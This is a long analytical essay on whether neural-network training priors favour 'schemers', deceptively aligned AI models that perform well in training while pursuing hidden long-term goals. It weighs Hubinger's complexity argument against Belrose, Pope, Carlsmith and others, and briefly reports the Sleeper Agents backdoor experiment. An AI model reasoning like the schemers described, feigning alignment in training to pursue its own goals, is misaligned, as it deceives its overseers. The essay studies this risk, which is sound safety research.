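Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, disputes the wider claim that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Gyges compares their case to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found. The number of possible proteins is irrelevant because evolution moves in small steps between proteins that already work. Similarly, developers start from human data and existing systems rather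 than drawing from the space of all possible minds. Gyges writes that the closest real equivalent to such a draw is a large untrained network, which outputs nothing or noise. Gyges credits Belrose and Pope, and concludes that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but that the number of possible minds does not make one inevitable.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to a passage in the same book about the many possible goals that could make an AI act nice. Their example is a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office and might be generous or planning to poison everyone. Even if most possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous, nobody would suspect the colleague on those grounds. The example works because we know a great deal about colleagues, and very few of them are poisoners. We don't have comparable knowledge of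 AI systems much more capable than today's. Neither piece estimates how much of parameter space schemers fill, so neither supplies what Turner asked for.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument, which holds that schemers are likely because they can have very simple goals. In their parody, an overfitting network can do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer, while a generalizing network must do something complicated there. By this reasoning, overfitting is simpler, and SGD should prefer it.

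This parody is much weaker than the first one. A network that gives a constant answer outside the training set still has to store the training answers. For the addition problem, that means 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each, or roughly 14,000 bits. A program for addition is far shorter, so a preference for simplicity correctly predicts that networks will learn to add rather than overfit. A schemer doesn't need to store the answers, because it can work out which ones to give from its goal and its understanding of training. Evan Hubinger's reply to the post builds on this difference. He agrees that one cannot count functions, but thinks that a count weighted by simplicity predicts generalization and still favours schemers.

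## The case that the same priors still favour schemers

Hubinger made this case two years before Belrose and Pope's post, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk to alignment researchers. He argues that schemers are the default outcome of machine learning. Since a schemer and an honest model can score equally well in training, the outcome depends on what leads training to produce one well-performing model rather than another. Hubinger borrows an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to distinguish blue examples of one shape from red examples of another, and it could do this perfectly using either colour or shape. Testing it with the colours swapped shows that it learned to use colour.

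### From random weights to the simplest model

Hubinger thinks researchers understand these preferences poorly, so he considers two simplified pictures. In the first, the final model depends heavily on the course of training. In the second, similar training runs all reach nearly the same simple solution. He expects schemers in both, but for different reasons. In the first, a small change makes a model's partly correct goals long-term, which immediately gives the model a motive to do whatever training rewards. Only the second picture draws on random networks, and Hubinger leaned slightly towards it.

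His evidence for the second picture includes work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared the probability that SGD produces a given function with the probability of getting that function by drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that do well on the training data. Hubinger describes the two probabilities as "pretty similar". If they were equal, training would only exclude the functions that don't fit the data, and the network prior would determine the relative odds of the rest. Researchers dispute how closely SGD follows this rule.

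Hubinger and Belrose would both replace a uniform count of functions with some other measure, and both take the random starting weights seriously as a source for it. They disagree about what that measure favours. Hubinger thinks it favours simple algorithms, and Carlsmith explains that simplicity here means the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. The Boolean experiments measured how well a table of 128 outputs compresses. The rest of Hubinger's argument depends on extrapolating from that result to short algorithms in a large model that plans.

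### Three reasons to follow the Bible

Hubinger assumes that training is eventually so hard and so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. If a model goes to the right of the screen rather than to the coin, for example, the developers move the coin. The models that remain all understand the goal and differ only in why they act on it.

Hubinger explains the difference with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher. In it, God wants people to follow the Bible, and three people do so perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it tells him, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal cares about something else, perhaps mathematics, but follows it because he doesn't want to go to hell. Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly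 aligned and deceptively aligned.

A Luther model contains a pointer to a description of what its developers want, rather than the description itself. The pointer is an instruction for finding that description in the model's picture of the world. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that cares about the first thing it sees. This is a simple way to find its mother, but it fails if the duckling sees a human first. A pointer that works in every training situation has to be more exact, since "what the man in that chair says" and "what the head of the company says" usually agree but sometimes don't.

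Hubinger then counts the possible Christs, Luthers and Pascals. There is essentially one Christ, because only one set of values is the same as God's. There are several Luthers, because there are equivalent Bibles and equivalent ways of pointing to them. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal as long as he expects punishment for disobedience. Picking out a member of a large class takes fewer bits than picking out a member of a small one, so on this first pass the Pascals are simplest.

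### The complexity sum

Hubinger gives a second version of the argument that compares costs directly. He treats a model as having three parts:

complexity of the model = complexity of its world model + complexity of its optimization procedure + complexity of its goal

The world model contains a model's knowledge, and the optimization procedure finds ways to reach a goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and similar planning ability, so these two terms cancel when we compare the models' complexity. A Christ model also needs a complete description of the training objective. A Luther model needs the simplest pointer that always finds that objective. A Pascal model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making paperclips. As developers train for more complicated objectives, the description and the pointer become more complex while the Pascal model's goal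 stays the same, so at some level of complexity the Pascal model, which is the schemer, becomes the simplest of the three.

Here he compares only the simplest goal in each class, on the grounds that under a simplicity prior the simplest member roughly represents the whole class. He also says that real models probably won't divide neatly into three parts.

The size of the gap matters as much as its direction. Hubinger describes it as a number of "bits underwater", where each bit doubles the odds in favour of a schemer. Ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one, and he thinks a fairly modest change to training might make up for that. Ten thousand bits could require developers to redesign training completely. He didn't know which was closer, though he told a commenter that he would be surprised if the gap were only one or two bits.

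When the same commenter asked for probabilities, Hubinger put the chance that deceptive alignment would eventually appear at about 90 per cent if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 70 per cent if they kept scaling up text prediction. He asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously.

The lower figure for text prediction fits the calculation, because "predict the text" is a simple objective that an honest model can represent compactly. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thought this led to an absurd result. If a simple objective makes scheming less likely, then training on every page that Reddit users link to with more than three upvotes should be considerably safer than training on whatever messy mixture a laboratory collects, because the first rule is simpler to state. It is hard to believe that a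 model's goals depend on that. The objection shows how much the calculation depends on the language used to describe the goal. Presumably the goal's simplicity should be measured in terms of the model's own concepts, but nobody has a way to do that for an imagined future system.

### What a schemer needs besides a goal

One listener objected that the sum leaves out some of a schemer's complexity. On this view, a schemer should be the more complex model because it needs its own goal, an understanding of training, and the reasoning that connects them. Hubinger replied that this confuses what a network stores with what it computes. A schemer doesn't have to store the conclusion that it should fetch gold coins today, because it can work that out each time it runs, using knowledge and planning ability that an honest model would need too. The extra computation makes the schemer slower but doesn't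 lengthen its description.

Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument in a later forum discussion. He agrees that deception requires long-term planning, which neither random networks nor GPT-2, an early language model, could do. But he says that anyone asking about the goals of a very powerful system has already assumed that training produced the ability to plan, so a random network's low chance of having it counts against honest and scheming models alike.

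This is a reasonable answer to Pope's llama example, in which drawing a picture is purely an addition to the task. It also means that the sampling experiments can't test Hubinger's claim directly, because a seven-input network doesn't do any planning.

The more serious objection is that an honest model can use the same knowledge as a schemer. A commenter on the talk pointed out that a schemer must have a full description of the training objective in its world model, or it couldn't pretend to pursue that objective. An honest model of the same ability has the same description, so its goal can simply refer to it. Referring to "what training is for" may then be about as simple as referring to "paperclips", which would remove most of the schemer's advantage.

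Hubinger's Luther models are meant to cover this case, and he thinks the right pointer is complex to specify because many nearby ones are slightly wrong. But the schemer also has to find the right description among the nearby ones, which it does by working out what training will reward. If the schemer can find it with a short piece of reasoning, a model that just wants to do what training rewards might find it with a short pointer. Such a model might be a reward-seeker rather than a saint, but it wouldn't be a schemer. Hubinger thinks models are unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, since it is usually complex to specify in terms of things in the model's environment. It is hard to say whether a pointer to reward is more complex than a pointer to paperclips.

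### The cost of thinking longer

Hubinger concedes that schemers are slower than honest models. An honest model goes straight to the task, while a schemer first has to reason that doing the task now will get it more gold coins later. If training favoured models that compute less, it would to that extent favour honest ones.

Hubinger doesn't expect this to help much, because developers build bigger models so that they can compute more. He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models of different sizes on a translation task. The smallest models that could fit the training data perfectly did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. He concludes that a preference for the least computation would produce models nobody wants, because real-world data follow patterns that are simple rather than quick to compute. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because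 bigger networks have more weights as well as more computation, and the results don't separate the effects of the two.

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith says he thinks the schemer's extra reasoning matters more than the simplicity of its goal. A reader of the talk added that computing power is always scarce, so even among models that generalize well there should be some pressure towards the faster ones. Hubinger suggested rewarding short reasoning on each question. He thought a model might then stop scheming on easy questions, where scheming takes extra effort, but not on hard ones that need long reasoning anyway.

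In the 2024 comments, Hubinger cites experimental evidence from *Sleeper Agents*, in which he and his colleagues trained models to behave badly when they saw a trigger and then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. He says the safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics in the thread replied that the team had trained the behaviour in directly, so the result may not apply to deception that a model arrives at in pursuit of some other goal. Hubinger accepted that the evidence wasn't definitive. The result counts against the idea that the extra thinking alone would make deception disappear, but it can't show how likely deception is to appear.

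### Why a line beats memorization

Belrose and Pope's best argument was that the same counting would predict overfitting. Hubinger replied in a comment on their post that they had refuted a cruder argument than his. He said he had always counted parameter settings or programs, never functions, and agreed that counting functions doesn't work. He then asked readers where the following reasoning goes wrong.

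Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. A learner could learn the line or memorize each point. There is only one way to implement the line, but there are countless ways to memorize, because a memorizer can do anything between and beyond the points. Memorization therefore has more total probability, and the learner will memorize.

Belrose and Pope would object to inferring "more probability" from "more ways". Hubinger accepts that inference but objects to the claim that there is only one way to implement a line. Many different programs draw the same line. Adding comments or junk code to the shortest one produces more programs, and each counts as another way to implement the line.

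Suppose a computer reads its program from a long tape, with each bit set by a fair coin toss. If the first 50 bits are enough to specify the line, and the computer ignores the rest, a random tape gives the line with probability 2^(−50). Now suppose there are 100 data points and each takes 8 bits to store. A memorizer needs 800 bits for the data and, say, 50 for instructions. If another 1,000 bits specify what it does everywhere else, there are 2^1,000 different memorizers. Each needs 1,850 exact bits and so has probability 2^(−1,850), which gives them a combined probability of 2^(−850).

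The line is therefore 2^800 times as probable as all the memorizers put together. The memorizers' variety doesn't raise their total probability, because their larger number and the smaller probability of each one cancel out, as with the llama pictures. The probability depends on how many bits a solution has to fix. On a tape of 1,850 bits, the line leaves 1,800 free and the memorizers leave only 1,000.

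This answers the overfitting parallel, at least for an argument about programs. Hubinger then uses the same parallel to argue that scheming is likely, saying that the absence of overfitting is "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely". Networks tend to find a short rule that covers a lot of data, and working out what training rewards and doing it might be such a rule. If networks usually memorized their training data, he would worry much less about scheming, though they would also be less capable. He also thinks larger networks favour simplicity more strongly, because they can run simple algorithms that take more computation.

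When Hubinger applies the method to goals, a schemer has to specify only that its goal is long-term, and the bits that determine which long-term goal it has are free. By this count, schemers could be favoured as a class even if no single scheming goal were as simple as the honest one. He says this depends on the contestable assumption that making a goal long-term takes fewer bits than specifying an honest goal in full.

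One commenter pointed out that Hubinger's argument also assumes only one non-scheming goal would earn high reward. Many things correlate closely with reward, and an AI with one of them as its goal might be safe enough in practice without being perfectly aligned. Hubinger agreed and said he had chosen the simplest possible model to show that the counting was consistent.

Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope makes a similar point without any theory of programs. He returns to the example of Bob's dinner. Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, although his city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure, but that is little evidence about his dinner. In the same way, the fact that SGD avoids overfitting is evidence against schemers only if SGD selects for some property that schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers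 may have it. Consistent behaviour in and out of training is another, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Carlsmith is asking Belrose and Pope to name the property, not defending Hubinger, since he finds simplicity arguments for scheming weak.

### Are counting and simplicity the same argument?

Byrnes thinks the counting argument and the simplicity argument are "two sides of the same coin". In the counting argument, the list that starts with "The goal is AARDVARK" and "The goal is ABACUS" is much longer than the list that contains only "The goal is HELPFULNESS". In the simplicity argument, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". Something has to follow the shorter string, and Byrnes suggests it could be whatever random bits happen to be in memory.

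At five bits per letter, the eleven letters of "helpfulness" take 55 bits. Random bits would spell it about once in 36 quadrillion attempts, so the counting advantage and the saving in length measure the same thing. Byrnes adds that insisting on the single simplest goal is no comfort, because that goal might be something like "blackness", which would also be badly misaligned.

The equivalence is correct for bit strings, and it explains why Hubinger can move between the two arguments. Whether it holds for networks is less clear. Byrnes's example works because every entry in the list is a word, so whatever fills the gap is a possible goal. If most random fillings gave nonsense or no goal, many more bits would have to be fixed to give a schemer a goal it could plan around. Random weights in an unused part of a network usually compute nothing recognizable. For the equivalence to hold, a network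 would need something like a slot that turns arbitrary contents into a long-term goal, and Belrose and Pope deny that networks have one.

Byrnes was answering someone who had argued that counting the options adds nothing once one weights them by simplicity. After this exchange, that person said he had been assuming networks favour fast computation over short programs, and that he needed to think more about deceptive policies. Byrnes agreed that a preference for speed would be some evidence against scheming, though possibly negligible.

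Another commenter in the same discussion doesn't much like the term "counting argument" and accepts that every count needs a measure. But he thinks that under any reasonable version of the network prior, unwanted ways of generalizing vastly outweigh wanted ones, even among those that fit the training data and have high prior probability. He doesn't limit this to human values, and he thinks no analysis of the prior would lead us to expect a model that simply deferred to its developers either.

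His opponent asked why this doesn't rule out everything deep learning already does. Nobody derived image classification or speech synthesis from an analysis of the network prior, yet both work. Language models trained on English examples of instruction-following can also follow instructions in other languages. He said an argument that predicts failure in all these cases "proves too much", but added that this doesn't make alignment easy or superintelligence safe.

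He is right that we can't infer that good generalization is improbable just because nobody can derive it. But the objection is weaker against Hubinger, whose method predicts the successes. In his account, networks learn to classify images for the same reason they learn the line: the intended rule is the shortest one that fits. Hubinger claims that goals are an exception, and the success of classifiers doesn't show whether he is right.

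### "Only one saint"

Turner questioned whether Hubinger had been counting parameter settings all along. Hubinger had said in the talk that there was essentially one Christ, or one "saint" in Cotra's terms. Turner argued that this makes no sense for parameter settings, because uncountably many settings give the same behaviour. Hubinger replied that the talk was a high-level presentation. He said there would be countably many saints among programs on an infinite tape, but finitely many under the measures he usually prefers, which limit total computation.

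Some of the symmetries Turner had in mind don't affect the comparison. Swapping neurons multiplies the parameter settings for a saint and for a schemer in the same network in the same way, so the ratio hardly changes. His other objection is stronger. He asked how Hubinger could count parameter settings when, by Hubinger's own account, nobody understands them well enough. Hubinger answered that he would be happy to count over the real parameter space but agreed that we don't yet know how, so he uses programs or circuits as stand-ins.

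Belrose rejects universal computers as stand-ins for neural networks. A universal computer can run programs of any length for any amount of time, while deep learning adjusts the numbers in a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. She sees no reason why results about universal computers should carry over to deep learning, and she prefers work on how actual networks respond to smooth and rapidly varying functions. She also denies that Hubinger's measure is neutral, because it gives exponentially more probability to short programs. Hubinger replies that the measure starts from fair coin tosses and that the preference for short programs follows from them.

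Hubinger said he could easily restrict his method to algorithms of a fixed size, and that any acceptable formalism must at least predict generalization. He compared formal reasoning to a proof-checker, which can catch a bad inference but can't verify the assumptions. Turner thought the formal notation made the argument seem more credible than it was, because the doubtful parts were the assumptions that a network divides into separate pieces and that description length governs its prior.

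Turner's complaint seems fair as a judgement of the positive case. The tape calculation shows that a way of counting can predict generalization without automatically excluding schemers, but it gives no reason to believe that such a count favours schemers in real networks.

Another commenter, who had used counting arguments himself, thought a sound version would be based on compression. Networks generalize by finding compact solutions, and a general ability to search for ways to reach a goal might be a compact solution to many problems. This ability would be the optimization procedure in Hubinger's sum. But he doubted that such internal search is compact in current architectures, and he expected most of the danger to come from other architectures.

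### How people put the argument now

The best-known recent versions leave out the mathematics. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, a page in the online resources for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might not pursue the goals its developers had in mind because "there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI that learned to paint a barn red might like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and would most likely have a mixture of many such preferences. If it became much smarter, those preferences could lead it to behave quite differently.

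The page supports this with the example of human evolution. Evolution "trained" people to reproduce, but most people don't want as many children as possible. In an informal online poll, only about 51 per cent of some 1,500 respondents said they would pay a dollar to have a million children born with one of their chromosomes. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously.

This version covers more than scheming, since a barn-painter that likes bright colours needn't be deceiving anyone. It also gives no measure over the possible motives, so it is closer to Carlsmith's hazy argument than to Hubinger's sum, and the experiments on random networks are only loosely relevant to it. They suggest that some of the "many ways" will be far more likely than others, but they don't show which ones.

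AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress, includes a similar count and an objection to it. It lists several kinds of goal that an advanced AI might develop, such as those its developers intended, and puts everything else under "other", which covers the vast majority of possible goals. But for most specific goals in that category, it is hard to explain plausibly why an AI would develop them, and training may favour the more salient candidates.

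In a 2026 forum discussion, a defender of counting arguments restated the case in terms of weights. He imagined every possible setting of the weights in a language model with a quadrillion layers. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and he expected a vanishingly small share of those to be friendly. His opponent thought this was a better starting point than a random goal for an idealized agent, and expected it to support a less pessimistic conclusion, but neither could estimate the friendly share.

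The defender didn't treat that share as a forecast. For illustration, he put the odds that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9,999, then supposed that training on human text might raise that to around 20 per cent and later training to perhaps 50. He said these were the first numbers that came into his head. Even so, the final figure in his example depends nearly entirely on the training data and very little on the count over random weights.

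## The case that the results say little about goals

Joe Carlsmith is between these two camps. He cites the random-network results, from a 2021 article by Chris Mingard, only as possible evidence. He thinks schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals than other models, but he gives this little weight in his estimate.

Carlsmith suspects that the exponential upper bound on P(f) is nearly trivial, because the proof builds its code from the distribution, so a likely function gets a short code word whatever the distribution is. Mingard calls the bound non-trivial, but Carlsmith says he doesn't yet see why. One reason is that the overhead in the proof includes a description of the parameter-function map and the initialization distribution. The bound is informative only if that description is short, which excludes a distribution rigged to favour one very complicated function. But the bound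 also applies to fitting polynomials, which can generalize badly, so it can't explain why networks generalize well. Carlsmith finds the sampling experiments more interesting because Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't depend on the network.

### Does simplicity help to earn reward?

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways in which simplicity could affect what training produces. In the first, a simple algorithm uses fewer parameters and leaves the rest free for other work that earns reward. SGD selects only for reward, and simplicity matters because it contributes to reward. In the second, SGD has an inductive bias towards simplicity, meaning that it favours simplicity in addition to reward and would tend to pick the simpler of two models with the same reward.

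Carlsmith finds the first story more convincing because we know that SGD selects for reward and that a network has a limited number of parameters. He compares the problem to predicting which house someone will buy. If the buyer is searching hard for the cheapest house and also has some tastes that nobody understands well, Carlsmith would base his prediction mostly on price.

The random-network results bear only on the second story. A randomly initialized network hasn't been trained on any reward, so any bias it has is a criterion separate from reward. The first story doesn't depend on these results, and it may not favour schemers much. Carlsmith thinks a simpler goal would save a tiny share of a large model's parameters, while the extra reasoning that scheming requires could reduce the model's reward.

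However, the house comparison is less useful when many houses have the same price. The worry about schemers starts from the possibility that they and honest models earn equal reward, in which case an extra criterion would decide between them. As a sign that such criteria exist, Carlsmith himself mentions that some networks reach zero training error while still doing badly on new examples, and then improve on new examples with further training. Training error can't explain that improvement, because it was already zero. Hubinger told him that the two stories are two ways of looking at the same question, but Carlsmith isn't convinced that the choice between them is unimportant.

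### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith also complains that people in this debate rarely say what they mean by simplicity. He separates three meanings:

- Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program someone would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is the notion Hubinger uses.
- Parameter simplicity is, roughly, how few parameters the network itself uses to run the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this notion because it doesn't require choosing a programming language.
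- Trivial simplicity is just high probability. If a town has a thousand equally likely murder suspects and half are men, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

If simplicity means description length, the choice of description language can matter, although theorists usually ignore the constant it adds. If the descriptions of two goals differ by a hundred bits and the constant is several hundred, a different language could reverse which goal is simpler.

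An argument can go wrong by moving from the third meaning to the first. Suppose 1,024 models would earn full reward, 1,023 of them are schemers, and each would take exactly a million lines of code. A preference for short programs wouldn't favour any of them. But if all the models are equally likely, it takes about a thousandth of a bit to specify that training produces a schemer and ten bits to specify that it produces the honest model. The schemers' advantage comes entirely from the assumption that all the models are equally likely. Someone who concluded that schemers are simple, and that SGD must favour them because it favours simplicity, would be counting that advantage twice.

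Treating the first two meanings as interchangeable is also risky. Hubinger says a schemer's extra reasoning makes it slower without making its description longer. That may be true of a program, which can reuse the same lines. Carlsmith points out that in a network the reasoning might need its own parameters, so a schemer could be simpler as code but more complicated as a network. The Boolean experiments can't settle whether this happens, because they measured only outputs.

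### Counting without simplicity

Carlsmith thinks the counting argument is strongest without any claim about simplicity. His hazy version starts from ignorance about what SGD favours. Adding that SGD favours simple goals would replace some of that ignorance with a specific claim, which might be false. The hazy argument therefore doesn't depend on the random-network results.

Carlsmith, in *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, adds that the counting argument also underlies many of the more specific arguments for expecting schemers.

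His reply to Belrose and Pope's overfitting parallel doesn't rely on simplicity either. He asks them to name a property that SGD selects for and schemers lack. He also asks what they would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, most people with no other information would say the chance that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass is about one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to work like a fair die. Someone who rejects all reasoning from indifference needs to explain why this answer seems right.

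The example is a good reply to Belrose's claim that indifference reasoning is always inappropriate, but it gives less support to counting goals. There is an obvious way to count a town's residents, while possible goals can be divided up in many ways that give different counts. Carlsmith's hazy counting argument allows for this by not turning the count into a ratio of probabilities, but that also makes it hard to say how much weight the count should get.

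Carlsmith worries in a footnote that scheming seems to him to deserve substantial weight partly because the people around him already take it seriously. He also told Belrose and Pope that good evidence about what SGD favours could quickly outweigh the counting argument, and that he would rather see that evidence than more debate about the principle of indifference.

### A count that nobody can run

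The natural place to look for such evidence is the space of real network parameters. In the 2024 comments, Hubinger conceded that nobody understood that space well enough to run the count there. Turner, who disagreed with him about much else, replied, "This is basically my position as well."

Defining the count is fairly easy. Turner wrote down the set of functions that give the right label for every training example:

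F = {f : f(x) = label(x) for every x in the training set}

The next questions are how much of parameter space produces functions in F, and what share of that belongs to schemers. With seven binary inputs, researchers could approach the first question by drawing billions of random networks and recording what each one computed. With a large language model, nobody could draw enough random networks to find even one that did well in training. Even with a collection of successful networks, researchers would still have to identify the schemers. They would need a way to read goals from weights, because schemers and honest models can give the same outputs in training.

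Neither Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 per cent nor Hubinger's 90 per cent therefore comes from measuring the network prior.

### Why should simpler functions be right?

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that there is also a gap in the usual account of why simplicity bias helps networks generalize. The paper is about prediction and doesn't discuss schemers, but Hubinger uses successful generalization to test his way of counting.

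Classical statistical learning theory guarantees that if a set of models has low capacity, meaning roughly that its members can't fit arbitrary labels, then with enough training data, the error of any model in the set will probably be about the same on the training data as on new data. This applies even to very complicated functions, provided the set of them is small. It doesn't apply to the sine curves sin(αx), even though they have only one adjustable number. Their capacity is infinite, because for any number of suitably placed points, some choice of α fits any labels on them.

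Learning theory's guarantee for models that can fit only a limited range of patterns doesn't cover large networks. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and standard networks still learned them almost perfectly. Many researchers instead explain generalization by saying that training picks simple functions from among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Mingard's 2025 paper as an example, but they know of no comparable theorem connecting an individual function's simplicity to its accuracy on new data. Some bounds for individual models exist, but they are informative only when the data have the right kind of structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word "simplicity" makes this assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simpler explanations.

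They consider three ways to fill the gap. The world might be simple, the way people collect and organize data might leave simple patterns in it, or the bias might suit only some tasks. They don't endorse any of these. For the third, they cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of ordinary ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

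In Mingard's tanh experiments, a stronger bias helped mainly with simple targets, which fits this last possibility quite well. But the researchers chose the targets, so the experiments don't show that targets outside the laboratory are simple.

The bias may still exist, and SGD could favour simple goals whether or not simplicity leads to truth. But these objections weaken the inference from successful prediction to goals, because many different biases could work equally well on photographs and still favour different goals. Carlsmith argues in a footnote that a preference for simplicity may help SGD because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but that there is no correct goal for a model to discover unless some moral theories are objectively true. To carry that preference over to goals, SGD would have to behave like a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple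 morality because simple theories have worked well elsewhere. That could happen, but we would need separate evidence for it.

### Skalse on singular learning theory

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the perceptron paper, found a similar gap in singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of learning that some alignment researchers use to study networks. The theory treats a network as a learner that begins with a probability distribution over its weights and updates that distribution on the data.

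The central idea of singular learning theory is that some changes to a network's weights don't change the function it computes. If a network has ten weights and can move in one direction without changing its function, it effectively has only nine. Where two such directions meet, it effectively has eight. The real log canonical threshold (RLCT) makes this count precise. With unlimited data, the learner's probability concentrates on well-fitting points with a low RLCT. This does not by itself show that these points compute simple functions, or that this is why networks generalize.

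Skalse denies that a low RLCT has to mean a simple function. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The simplest function that fits the single data point (1, 1) is f(x) = 1. Skalse says the theory favours a more complicated polynomial because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. A basic count doesn't support this, since it gives ten free dimensions for both the constant 1 and x⁴. To get the constant 1, θ₁ must equal 1 and each of the other four products must contain a zero. To get x⁴, the first four coefficients must be zero and the last five parameters must multiply to 1.

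The general point doesn't depend on this example. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, agreed that someone could build a learner in which the RLCT and ordinary simplicity disagree. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse said he couldn't have described his own criticism better than Murfet did.

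Skalse also wrote that the theory ignores the initial distribution and the parameter-function map. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the RLCT depends on both. That is correct, but the theorems apply to many maps, so someone still has to work out which functions have a low RLCT in a real network.

Skalse still prefers the explanation of generalization he drew from the random-network results, but he says the results don't show exactly which kind of complexity networks avoid. He guesses that for fully connected networks it is the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function. He also thinks it fairly likely that architecture has a large effect on whether a model learns to pursue goals. If so, a prior measured in one small fully connected network could be a poor guide to goals in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

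Supporters of singular learning theory have since applied it to questions closer to this one. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents it as a way to connect training data with the structures that form inside a model. Such a connection is closer to what we would need to count schemers than a table of outputs is, but the theory doesn't yet provide a count.

### Weak evidence is still evidence

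Someone could accept most of these criticisms and still object to setting the random-network results aside. Any estimate of the probability of scheming gives some possibilities more weight than others. If we don't take those weights from the initialization distribution, which developers at least know exactly, we have to get them somewhere else, and Carlsmith admits that his own may partly reflect the opinions of people around him.

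This is a fair objection, but the value of weak evidence depends on knowing which way it points. Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's 25 per cent probability of scheming and thinks the network prior either doubles or halves the odds. Doubling them would give 40 per cent and halving them about 14. If the two seem equally likely, the average is 27 per cent, barely above the starting estimate. Someone 70 per cent confident that the prior favours schemers would end up at about 32 per cent, and someone equally confident of the opposite at about 22.

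Belrose and Hubinger each think they know the direction, but they disagree about it. Pope's llama example and Hubinger's complexity sum are arguments about what a capable model would contain, and sampling small random networks hasn't tested either one.

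## Whether many complicated goals outweigh one simple goal

Belrose and Hubinger agree that counting functions proves nothing on its own. The probability of a class of functions is the number of functions in it multiplied by their average probability. So whether complicated functions are together more likely than simple ones depends on how fast the number of functions grows with complexity and how fast the probability of each one falls.

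### Growth and decline

There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the number. The exponential bound on P(f) falls by a factor of 2^a for each extra bit. If a is 1 and functions stay near the bound, the growth and the decline cancel.

Mingard and colleagues checked this in their seven-input tanh networks by adding up the probabilities of all the functions at each level of complexity:

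P(K) = sum of P(f) over every f with complexity K

If someone draws functions uniformly, the probability P(K) of getting a function of complexity K doubles with each added bit of complexity, and about half of all functions have the maximum complexity. In networks with a narrow spread of initial weights, P(K) was nearly flat, so a random network was about as likely to compute some very simple function as some very complicated one. The team writes that the bias toward simple functions "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

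The total frequency of complicated functions is in one way better evidence than the frequencies of individual functions, because sampling can measure it directly. Complicated functions as a group turn up often, but a particular one will almost never turn up twice in 100 million draws, so researchers have to extrapolate its probability.

Zipf's law gives the same result. If the function at rank r has probability 1/(89r), the functions between rank r and rank 2r together have probability 1/128, whatever r is, because it takes 128 doublings to cover all 2^128 functions and each doubling gets an equal share. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) argues that a prior of this shape is necessary for efficient learning. A flatter prior leaves errors on new examples, and a steeper one makes many target functions too hard to find.

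When the initial weights had a wide spread, a was below 1 and most of the probability went to complicated functions. In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues tested how this affects learning by training on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarding any function above a chosen complexity limit. When they raised the limit beyond the target function's complexity, an unbiased learner's errors grew steadily. The narrow network's errors hardly changed, so having the extra complicated functions available did it little harm.

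"Exactly" is a strong word for a result that relies on Lempel-Ziv complexity and short strings. If a were really 0.99, the total probability would shift towards complicated functions by a factor of only about 2.4 across 128 bits, which is easy to miss, but by a factor of 2^100 across 10,000 bits.

### One intended function and its exceptions

Suppose, for example, that training fixes the outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs, and that each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K). Then 2^64 functions fit the training data, and one of them, f, is the function the developers intended.

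Now take the functions that differ from f on exactly one unseen input. There are 64 of them. To describe one, we can describe f, add that there is an exception, and name the input. Naming one of 64 inputs takes 6 bits. Call the remaining overhead c bits. Each of these functions is then 2^(−(6+c)) times as probable as f, and together they have

64 × 2^(−(6+c)) = 2^(−c)

times the probability of f. The 64 has cancelled. If c is 10, the exceptions together have about a thousandth of the probability of f, and if c is 1, they have half.

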